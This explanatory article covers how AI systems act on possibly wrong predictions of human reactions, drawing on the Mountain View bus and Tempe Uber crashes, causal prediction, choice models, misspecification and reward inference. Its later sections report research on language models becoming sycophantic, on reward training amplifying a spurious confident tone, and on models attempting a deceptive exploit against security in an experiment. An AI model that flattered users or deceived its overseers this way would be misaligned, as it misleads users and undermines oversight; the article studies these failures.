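# How an AI system should act when its predictions of human reactions may be wrong

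## What it means to act on a predicted reaction

Many AI systems choose what to do partly by predicting how people will respond. A self-driving car pulls out if its software predicts that the driver behind will make room, and an assistant program sends a message because it predicts that its user will approve. A system's model of people is whatever it uses to predict what a person or group will do, say or approve of. A predicted reaction is a prediction of how people will respond to one of the system's actions. Such predictions can be wrong, and often nobody has compared them with what real people do in the case at hand. How a system should act under that doubt is a question for decision theory and statistics as much as for robotics and machine learning.

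An early and well-documented case is a low-speed collision in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016. A Google self-driving Lexus was about to turn right from El Camino Real, a wide boulevard. The lane had room for two lines of traffic, so the car had pulled over to the kerb to let others pass on its left. Sandbags around a storm drain then blocked its path. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), a monthly report from the Google project that later became Waymo, says that the car stopped, let some vehicles pass, and began angling back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph. A public bus was approaching at 15 mph. The car had detected the bus, and its software predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. The bus kept going, and the car hit its side.

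Nobody was hurt, and *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) put the repairs to the bus at $2,000 to $3,000. Google accepted part of the blame for a crash for the first time. The car's sensors worked, but it wrongly predicted how the bus driver would react. "We thought the bus was going to slow down," said Chris Urmson, the head of the project, in an interview quoted in DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016). The test driver, who was there as a safeguard, was watching the bus in the mirror but also expected it to slow or stop, and did not take over.

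Two details make the prediction look shakier in hindsight. Pritchard noted from the video that the bus was little more than a car's length behind the vehicle in front, which left a poor gap to merge into. The manoeuvre was also new. The Mercury News' *Google self-driving car hits public bus near Mountain View headquarters* (2016) traced the mistake to a software change, only weeks old, that made the cars keep to the right side of wide lanes, so the fleet probably had little experience of pulling back out in front of a bus. Google reviewed the incident and thousands of variations on it in a simulator, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. Driverless cars now have a much better record than human drivers where they operate. Waymo counted 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026,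 and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2026), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile in data from 2021 to 2024.

### Behaviour and reaction

Google's correction concerned a general behaviour, how readily large vehicles yield. The planning software had to predict a specific reaction, whether this bus would yield if the car pulled out at that moment. A system can be good at one kind of prediction and bad at the other.

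Engineers have known for some time that a planner needs to predict how others will react to its own actions. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021), a paper with several Waymo co-authors, frames the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Most prediction models at the time forecast other vehicles' paths from the scene and its recent past, without taking the car's own future actions as input. Such a model has to average over everything the car might do, or ignore the interaction. Tolstaya and colleagues instead gave their model one vehicle's future path and trained it to predict another's, using logs of 19 million driving scenarios. Including the first vehicle's future path cut the average error by about 10%.

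That looks like a model of reactions. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argued that it is something else, and that a planner takes a risk in consulting it. Their objection turns on where the records come from. Suppose that half the drivers on a main road would let a merging car in and half would not. Suppose also that human drivers who want to merge watch for a sign, such as a slight slowing, and pull out only when they see it. Then every recorded merge has a yielding driver in it, and a model that learns from the records will put the chance of yielding, given that a car pulls out, at 100%. A robot car that pulls out without waiting for the sign will find a driver disposed to yield only half the time. In the notation of causal statistics,

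$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{pull out}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{pull out})) = 0.5,$$

where "do" marks an action that somebody imposes on the situation, as opposed to one that an observer sees arise from it.

Tang and colleagues used a simulation to show how a conditional prediction can be wrong about a driver's reaction. Two cars start 15 metres from the point where their paths cross, the human-driven one at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5. The slower robot would normally tend to give way, but here it accelerates hard. When the researchers predicted the human driver's path conditional on the robot's path, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When they simulated the manoeuvre, the human-driven car sometimes did not yield, and when it did, it braked much later than predicted. The conditional prediction describes a driver who knows the robot's whole plan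 in advance, whereas a real driver sees the plan only as it unfolds.

More careful scoring against recorded data does not remove the problem, and may hide it. The recorded drivers were all responding to one another, so a model that exploits this link will fit the records better than one that describes what happens when a car imposes its plan. Tang and colleagues concluded that the wrong model will always score higher if accuracy on recorded data is the only measure. They proposed an additional test, which checks whether the later part of a car's plan alters the prediction of what others do earlier. It should not, since nobody can react to a move before it happens. Trajectron++, then a leading prediction model, failed when they tested it. The test catches only one kind of mistake, however, because a model that ignored the car's plan would pass and still be useless for predicting reactions.

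The underlying problem is that records show the outcomes of actions somebody took, but not how people would have responded to other actions (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*). Filling that gap requires either assumptions about cause and effect or some form of experiment, and experiments on strangers are often not an option. A vehicle, for example, cannot try out actions on a public road to see what happens (Howard and Kunze, 2023, *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*). A simulator such as Google's avoids the danger of testing on the road, but the simulated bus driver needs a rule for responding, which is itself a model of people.

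The same problem occurs outside traffic. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes public agencies that bought accurate predictions and got little improvement from them. A school may correctly forecast which pupils are likely to drop out and still not know which of them would respond to extra help. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested that it had little or no effect. A large pilot study gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. The tool's usefulness depended on how the caseworkers reacted to it, but its forecasts were about the jobseekers.

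### Where models of people sit in current systems

A self-driving car's model of people supplies predictions to its motion planner, the software that picks the car's path for the next few seconds. A simple planner forecasts everyone else's path and fits the car's path around them. A more interactive one makes a separate forecast for each path the car might take. The model in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) predicted that another vehicle would go first if the car planned to stop, and would yield if the car planned to drive through at speed. In another scene, it wrongly predicted that other vehicles would carry on regardless of the car's plan, so it predicted false collisions for some plans. This error would make a car too timid, while the opposite error in the robot-car simulation would make it too bold.

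Interactive planners are still in the minority. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) presents one that averages the cost of each candidate path over the reactions predicted for that path. But according to *INTERACT* (2026), most prediction models still use only past movements, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds the same of the benchmarks researchers use to compare them. The survey adds that the usual scores treat all errors alike, even though a bad forecast about a car that is about to cross the planner's path can be catastrophic, while an equally bad one about a car turning away hardly matters.

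Chat assistants depend on a different model of people. Developers collect human ratings of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a new answer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant does not need to predict the user's approval when it answers a question, because the developers have already built that prediction into it. The missing-data problem arises here in another form, because training pushes the assistant towards answers unlike any the raters saw, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them.

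Developers also need users to train and test assistants with, and real users are slow and expensive. A user simulator is a language model that plays the user instead. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) surveys recent work in which assistants learn from conversations with simulators, mostly general-purpose models instructed to play a role. In tests, the simulator may also grade the conversation afterwards, so it predicts both what a user would say and what the user would think of the result. An agent that does well has shown that it can handle the simulator, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) cautions that a claim about real users needs separate evidence from people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests of AI agents had widely adopted simulated users, while earlier work overlooked validating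 the simulators by comparing their predictions with real people's responses in cases like those where they will be used.

Personal agents bring the problem closest to ordinary life because they deal with third parties on their users' behalf. OpenAI launched one, Dots, in September 2026, and says it can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and gave those in the United States a Wallet feature that completes purchases with the user's approval. An agent that asks for approval doesn't have to predict the user's answer, but every step it takes without asking relies on such a prediction, even if no one has written it down as a number.

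### From a prediction to a choice

A prediction alone does not tell a system what to do. The standard rule for getting from one to the other is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that scores how good an outcome is. For each available action $a$, the system lists the possible reactions $r$, multiplies the utility of each outcome by the chance of that reaction, and adds up the results:

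$$EU(a) = \sum_r P(r \mid do(a)) \, U(a, r).$$

The system then takes the action with the highest total. The "do" matters because the rule uses the probability of each reaction if the system itself acts. As in the merging example, how often a reaction followed other people's actions in past records may be a poor estimate of that probability. The rule also counts the less likely reactions. A car that considered only the likeliest one would pull out whenever the bus was more likely than not to yield, and would collide fairly often.

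Where do the probabilities come from? One common source is the noisily rational model of choice, also called the Boltzmann model after the physicist whose formula it borrows. It treats a person as someone who tends to choose what is best by their own lights but makes mistakes, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If option $c$ is worth $u(c)$ to the person, the chance that they choose it is

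$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta u(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta u(c')}}.$$

The model assumes that a person is exponentially more likely to choose better options. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose the best one. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and as it grows their chance of choosing the best option approaches 100%. If yielding is worth one unit more to a driver than going first, the predicted chance of yielding is 50% when $\beta$ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

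The formula also runs backwards. Given a record of choices, one can look for the utilities that make those choices most likely, and this is how many systems learn what people want. Reward models usually rest on the version with two options, the Bradley–Terry model of statistics, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

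The model is popular largely because it is convenient, but its predictions can change with how the modeller lists the options. Suppose a driver finds yielding and going first equally attractive, so that each has a chance of one half. If the modeller splits yielding into two equally attractive options, "brake gently" and "brake a little less gently", the predicted chance of yielding rises to two thirds, though nothing about the driver has changed. Getting the utilities wrong is a worse failure. If the driver prefers going first by one unit, and $\beta$ is 3, the true chance of yielding is about 5%, but a model with the preference reversed predicts about 95%. That figure reflects how reliably the model assumes the driver will act on the preference, and doesn't account for the chance that the modeller has the preference wrong.

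A small invented case will serve to compare the rules for acting. An assistant notices that a client meeting clashes with something else in its user's diary. It can reschedule the meeting without asking, send the client a provisional proposal that it can later withdraw, or do nothing. The payoffs depend on whether the user welcomes what it did:

| Action | User welcomes it | User does not |
|---|---|---|
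| Reschedule the meeting | +10 | −50 |
| Send a provisional proposal | +4 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The assistant can also ask the user first, at a loss of 1 for the interruption. The loss in the top row is large because an unwanted change can mean that the client has already been told, the old slot may be gone, and the user has to apologise for something they never decided.

Write $p$ for the chance that the user would welcome the rescheduling. Its expected utility is

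$$10p - 50(1 - p) = 60p - 50,$$

which is above zero, the value of doing nothing, only when $p$ exceeds 50/60, or about 0.833. At $p = 0.8$ the user will probably be pleased and the assistant should still leave the meeting alone, because on average it would lose 2.

Everything then depends on $p$, which the assistant can't reliably estimate from the diary. Suppose the user has gone along with 19 of the last 20 changes to client meetings, which suggests 0.95. The user proposed or a client requested each of those changes, at a moment when somebody had reason to think it would suit. The diary holds no case in which a program moved a meeting unasked, so the 0.95 doesn't measure how the user would react if the assistant did that.

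## Chance, rival models and missing hypotheses

The assistant's figure of 0.95 could be wrong for more than one reason, and the reason determines whether more records would help.

Suppose first that the developers had tried rescheduling without asking on thousands of similar users, and 90% had welcomed it. The assistant would then have good reason to trust its model, and its remaining uncertainty about this user's reaction would be due to chance. More trials of the same kind would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not change the one-in-ten risk of annoying this user. Rescheduling would be worth 60 × 0.9 − 50 = 4 points on average, so the assistant should go ahead and expect to annoy one user in ten.

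Suppose instead that nobody has run such trials, and two models of people look equally plausible. One predicts that users accept 90% of changes, and the other predicts 50%, so the forecast is the average, 70%. Model uncertainty is the doubt about whether a model is right, separate from the chances the model assigns. A trusted model that put the chance at 70% would lead to the same decision today, since rescheduling would lose 8 points on average either way. But if the user rejects one change, the forecast from the two rival models falls to 57%, and if the user accepts one, it rises to 76%, while the trusted model's forecast hardly moves. With enough records, the doubt about which rival is right disappears, and the only uncertainty left is due to chance.

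Now suppose that both models are wrong because they ignore the size of a change, which affects how people react. This is misspecification, which means that none of the hypotheses the system considers describes how people really behave. More data still makes the system more certain of whichever hypothesis fits the records best, even though that hypothesis is false. Statisticians call uncertainty due to chance "aleatoric" and uncertainty that evidence could remove "epistemic". Misspecification is harder to classify because the system divides 100% of its probability among the hypotheses it considers, leaving none for the possibility that they are all false.

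### How a learner becomes confidently wrong

Bayesian learning, the standard method of updating on evidence, multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much better one of them predicted each observation. Suppose the assistant considers only the 90% and 50% models, at even odds, and watches 20 small changes, such as moving a meeting by a quarter of an hour. People accept 19 of them. The odds in favour of the 90% model become

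$$\frac{0.9^{19} \times 0.1}{0.5^{20}} \approx 14{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

The client meeting would have to move to another day, and people accept only 10% of changes that large. The assistant predicts a 90% chance of acceptance, so it expects to gain 4 points by rescheduling. The true average is a loss of 44 points (60 × 0.1 − 50).

The assistant will lose many points before it corrects this. Each rejection cuts the odds by a factor of five. If people reject the first five large changes, which is more likely than not, the odds fall to about 4.5 to 1 and the forecast to just under 83%, slightly below the break-even point of 83.3%. The assistant then stops, having lost 250 points, and still predicts that people would accept about 83% of large changes, when they actually accept 10%. If it kept observing reactions to large changes, it would eventually become sure of the 50% model, because that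 is the lowest acceptance rate it can consider.

The general rule involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts events that follow another. If people really accept a share $q$ of changes and a model predicts a share $m$, the divergence is

$$D = q \ln\frac{q}{m} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-m}.$$

The divergence is zero when the model is right. When every hypothesis is wrong, Bayesian learning comes to favour the one with the smallest divergence, even if it is a poor guide to action. If people accepted 75% of all changes, whatever their size, the divergence would be 0.092 for the 90% model and 0.131 for the 50% model. After 300 acceptances in 400 cases, the odds for the 90% model over the 50% model would be nearly 5 million to 1, and the assistant would keep making changes that lose an average of 5 points each.

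In the second example, a system that monitors how well its model fits could detect the problem. A model with a 90% acceptance rate predicts about 360 acceptances in 400 cases, and the 300 observed are too few to be plausibly explained by chance. The same check would find nothing wrong with the 20 small changes, because 19 acceptances fit a 90% rate. The error there is in applying the model to large changes, when the records contain only small ones.

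Adding a hypothesis can help before any new data arrives. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that size matters and that it doesn't. If size matters, large changes have their own acceptance rate, either 90% or 50%. Responses to small changes provide no evidence about that rate, so the assistant's forecast for a large change averages 90% (if size doesn't matter) and 70% (if it does), giving 80%. At that rate, rescheduling would lose 2 points on average, so the assistant leaves the meeting alone. This is the right decision, although the true rate of 10% is still missing from the assistant's list.

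### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never predicted her path correctly.

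To predict an object's movement, the software first classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then combined a typical goal for that class with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. A vehicle in a traffic lane would usually get the goal of driving along the lane. An object in the "other" class got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from crosswalks got no explicit goal either. The software could have predicted a mid-block crossing from the woman's speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and started again.

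| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
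| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

For about four seconds, the car tracked a woman walking towards its lane, but it only ever predicted that she would move along the road or stay still. New sensor readings could only switch the software between those predictions. The software also repeatedly lost her tracking history, which made matters worse because a few seconds of past positions would have shown that she was moving sideways.

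Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but this had not supplied the missing hypothesis. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber's training prepared them for jaywalkers. People at Uber therefore knew about the behaviour but had not included it in the software as a possible goal. After the crash, Uber added that goal and made the software keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. It also classified her correctly as a pedestrian, so the simulation can't show how much the added goal contributed.

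The woman could have survived the wrong prediction if Uber had designed the car's braking differently. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision, and by then it was too late to prevent it. Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

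The last safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Neither she nor the Volvo system depended on Uber's list of goals, so either could have compensated for its omissions.

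### Inferring what people want from what they do

A wrong forecast of where someone will walk becomes obvious within seconds, but errors can last much longer when a system uses its model of people to infer what they want, because nobody can observe a person's preferences directly to check the inference. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts with recorded actions and works backwards through a model of choice, most often the Boltzmann model, to infer a reward function, the field's term for a person's utilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that every such model will be misspecified to some degree. The important question is then whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward.

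Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. The discouraging theorem covers problems in which actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. It shows that for any model of the person, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, but whose reward function the system gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value, so it can be arbitrarily large if the range of candidate rewards is unlimited.

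The proof works by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions. In the paper's illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ determines whether they prefer high or low numbers. Suppose someone has a $\theta$ close to zero and so prefers low numbers, but is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around, say, 0.97. If the interval is narrow enough, this deviation barely changes their overall behaviour. But if the one recorded choice falls inside the interval, the system will infer that the person prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, because real biases don't depend on which actions a system happens to record.

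Their encouraging theorem rules out habits of this kind by assumption. It requires the probability of each action to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters. Roughly, as the parameters change steadily in one direction, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Under that condition,

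$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model})\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

A linear limit can still be loose. If $c$ is small, the right-hand side is large. For people who misjudge how the world responds to their actions, the paper limits the divergence to the size of the misjudgement times $2|A|R_{max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of available actions, $R_{max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight once for each step into the future. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the multiplier is 40,000.

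The experiments were more reassuring than that figure. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted and overconfident people in small grid mazes, and found that the reward error stayed small when the model was nearly right. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their model from near-perfect play towards the way the ten people played, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. But this was an easy test, because the reward had only one unknown number and the "true" human behaviour was a program trained to imitate all ten players at once.

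Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out how far a person's behaviour may depart from the standard models before the inferences become faulty. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which the error stays below a chosen threshold, and concludes that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". This is compatible with the encouraging theorem, which holds only for people who satisfy its condition; the disagreement is about whether real people do. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, and warn that anyone who relies on the theorem's limit on error where it doesn't apply could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

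### Biases and overlooked options

The standard assumption of Boltzmann choice may be quite inaccurate, since it allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested what happens when people are biased in ways the model leaves out. They used simulated people because there is no independent record of real people's true preferences to check the inferences against. Some were short-sighted, some were optimistic, some were especially averse to losses, and some overestimated their control over events. Inference that wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice sometimes did worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the starting probabilities.

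In one of their examples, a short-sighted person in a grid maze walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far off to enter the person's planning. A Boltzmann chooser would take that route only if the near reward were worth nearly as much as the far one. A system that assumes Boltzmann choice therefore concludes that the person values the near reward nearly as much, when the person only failed to look far enough ahead.

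Chan and colleagues found that a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better results than the Boltzmann assumption. Even a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness was an improvement. Biased behaviour could also reveal more than rational behaviour, provided the system modelled the bias correctly. In a simulated merging task, drivers who planned far ahead behaved much the same whatever speed they preferred, so the system learned almost nothing about their preferences from watching them. Short-sighted drivers behaved differently depending on how much they cared about speed. But each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once.

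A system can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet that held more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

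The researchers sorted such errors by how the robot's list of options differed from the person's and by who had access to the best option. They then simulated each type in grid mazes and measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the correct list. The median regret was zero for every type, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did. But in the worst type, mean regret was 2.06, compared with 0.23 and roughly zero for the two most similar types, and the highest value was almost 25. In this worst type, the best option is on the robot's list but not open to the person, and the person also has options that the robot overlooks. If the person chooses the least bad of several poor options, and that option is the worst on the robot's list, the robot concludes that they want the opposite of what they do want. It would misread their later corrections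 in the same way.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, which makes the worst type of error less likely. That wouldn't have helped in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long. The diary assistant faces a similar problem with changes clients requested, because refusing an important client may not have been a real option.

These problems also affect chat assistants through their reward models. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods of training on human feedback are highly sensitive to errors in the assumed preference model, such as Bradley–Terry. Given enough data, the paper's alternative method reaches the right answer if either the preference model or the estimate of the language model that produced the rated answers is correct, but it has no such guarantee if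 both are wrong.

Training can also make an existing error worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a mixture of what people truly accept and some spurious feature that raters happened to reward. Suppose that feature is a confident tone, and that raters mostly saw confident answers that were also good, so the reward model predicted their ratings well. On a new question, people would accept a cautious answer 80% of the time and a confident one 60% of the time. If the reward gives equal weight to acceptance and confidence, the cautious answer scores 0.4 and the confident one 0.8. An assistant that initially gave each answer half the time would have an acceptance rate of 70%. Strong training on this reward would make it give the confident answer about 98% of the time, lowering acceptance to about 60%.

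### Beliefs that confirm themselves

The records so far show what people did before the system acted on its model. Once a system learns from the results of its own actions, its errors can affect the evidence it collects. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that this explains several persistent faults in language models, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They use mathematics from economic theory, in which an agent repeatedly acts, fits the best available model to the results, and chooses the best action according to that model. A behaviour is stable if the evidence it produces keeps justifying it.

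In their account of sycophancy, an agent can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Users reward agreement with probability $p_S$ and correction with probability $p_H$. The agent, however, has a belief with only one adjustable number, $\theta$. It takes agreement to succeed with probability $\theta$ and correction with probability $1-\theta$, so it can't represent a world in which users like both. If it agrees a share $\pi$ of the time, its best-fitting belief is

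$$\theta^* = \pi p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H),$$

and it prefers to agree whenever this exceeds one half. Suppose users reward 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. Correcting is plainly better. But an agent that always agrees sees a success rate of 60%, infers that corrections would succeed only 40% of the time, and goes on agreeing. According to the theory, honesty is the only stable outcome if users reward more than half of corrections and fewer than half of agreements. If they reward fewer than half of both, the agent switches back and forth indefinitely, since whatever it is doing makes the alternative look better.

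The result follows from the paper's premises and depends heavily on them. One premise is that language models represent users in a way that forces a trade-off between agreement and honesty, and the paper does not look inside any model to check this. Misspecification is also not the only thing that keeps the agent in the first example trapped. An agent with separate estimates for agreement and correction could also stay stuck if it never corrected anyone, because it would get no evidence about corrections. The paper's correctly specified agent avoids this problem because the theory gives it the true success rates from the start. Even the agent with the one-number belief would escape if it corrected users more than a quarter of the time. The endless switching illustrates misspecification better, since an agent with two separate estimates would eventually settle.

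Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each model chose repeatedly between agreeing with the user and correcting them, with its last ten choices and their rewards in the prompt. The results broadly matched the predictions. The models were reliably honest where the theory predicted honesty, varied from run to run when users rewarded both actions, and switched most often when users rewarded neither. But a much simpler rule, repeating an action that earned a reward and changing after one that didn't, would produce a similar pattern without any belief about users. Xu and colleagues also treat reading a history in a prompt as Bayesian learning and leave the models' weights unchanged, so the experiment is weak evidence about how training produces sycophancy.

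The deception experiment provides even weaker evidence. The models could take a safe action worth 10 points or attempt a deceptive exploit that gained 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if security caught it. The exploit is worth trying only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. In theory, an agent that can't consider a risk above 10% will keep trying it however often it fails, just as the diary assistant could never arrive at an acceptance rate below 50%. The "overconfident" models behaved this way even when they were certain to get caught. But their instructions stated that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The experiment therefore shows that the models followed an instruction to hold on to a belief, but not that training gives them such beliefs.

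Xu and colleagues propose deliberately limiting what an agent can believe, so that no evidence could make a dangerous action look worthwhile. Models instructed to assume a risk above 90% almost never attempted the exploit, even when the true risk was zero. This excess caution may be acceptable when the aim is to prevent deception. But a diary assistant that could never put the chance of acceptance above 80% would never move a client meeting unasked, even for users who welcome such changes 99% of the time. Such a limit is a deliberate misspecification, and it is safe only if the designer knows beforehand which mistake would be worse. A car that could never predict that another driver would yield might avoid a collision like the one in Mountain View, but it could also wait a very long time to join a busy road.

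## How well AI systems predict people in 2026

The diary assistant has to predict how one particular user would react to a specific action. Current AI models of people are better at the easier task of predicting how a large group will answer a familiar question, and much worse at predicting how its members will differ. Published results range from near-human accuracy to almost none, largely because researchers have measured different things.

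### What a test can measure

The easiest thing to predict is a group average, such as the share of users who would welcome a rescheduled meeting. A model may also need to reproduce the spread of answers, with about as many enthusiasts and objectors as the real population has. Predicting which person gives which answer is harder. Some tests measure the effect of an intervention, meaning how much people's responses change when somebody changes their situation. Of these measures, this is the closest to predicting a reaction. Other tests put a simulated person into a live conversation and compare its behavior with that of real people.

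A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose five users rate the idea of an assistant that moves meetings without asking, from 1 (hate it) to 7 (love it), and three models predict their ratings.

| User | Real answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Elena | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
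| **Average** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.4 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| **Correlation** | | none | 0 | 0.98 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's 6-point width. Correlation measures whether people with higher predicted answers also gave higher answers. It is 1 if predictions and answers rise together in a straight line and 0 if the predictions don't help tell people apart.

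Model A predicts a 4 for everyone. It gets the average exactly right and has decent accuracy, but its predictions don't distinguish between individuals. Model B gets the average and the spread right but assigns the answers to the wrong people. Model C puts people in almost the right order, but its predictions are too high for nearly all of them. Model A would be good enough for a company deciding whether the feature is popular enough to build, but it wouldn't help an assistant decide whether to move Ana's meeting.

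Most researchers have tested for what Model A does well. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people. Of the 52 that applied such predictions to data, 35 tested only averages and 11 tested the spread. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, but they used scores on which Model A can do well, and none compared its results with those of a Model A.

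### Group averages

Market researchers have reported some of the best results. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier et al., 2025) used 57 Colgate-Palmolive surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. Language models that have to give a rating as a number tend to produce too narrow a range, so Maier and colleagues had the model describe in words how likely it was to buy the product. They then converted the text into a rating based on how close its meaning was to a set of reference statements. The simulated ratings had a realistic spread and reached 90% of the reliability that people show on retesting. That is useful for choosing between product ideas, although the surveys recorded what people said they would buy, not what they bought.

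A test of a commercial product supports the same conclusion. CMOtech UK quoted the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna as saying that, on most questions, simulated respondents from the company Electric Twin "landed within the same range as the responses of real people". This result is less impressive if the human samples differed widely from one another, because a wide range is easier to land within.

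AI systems have been tested on political polling for longer, with more mixed results. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with a large US election survey and found that the averages were close. But ChatGPT's answers varied too little, and the statistical relationships between them often differed from those in the human data. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over three months, so a developer who validates a model of people built on someone else's language model can't assume that it will stay accurate.

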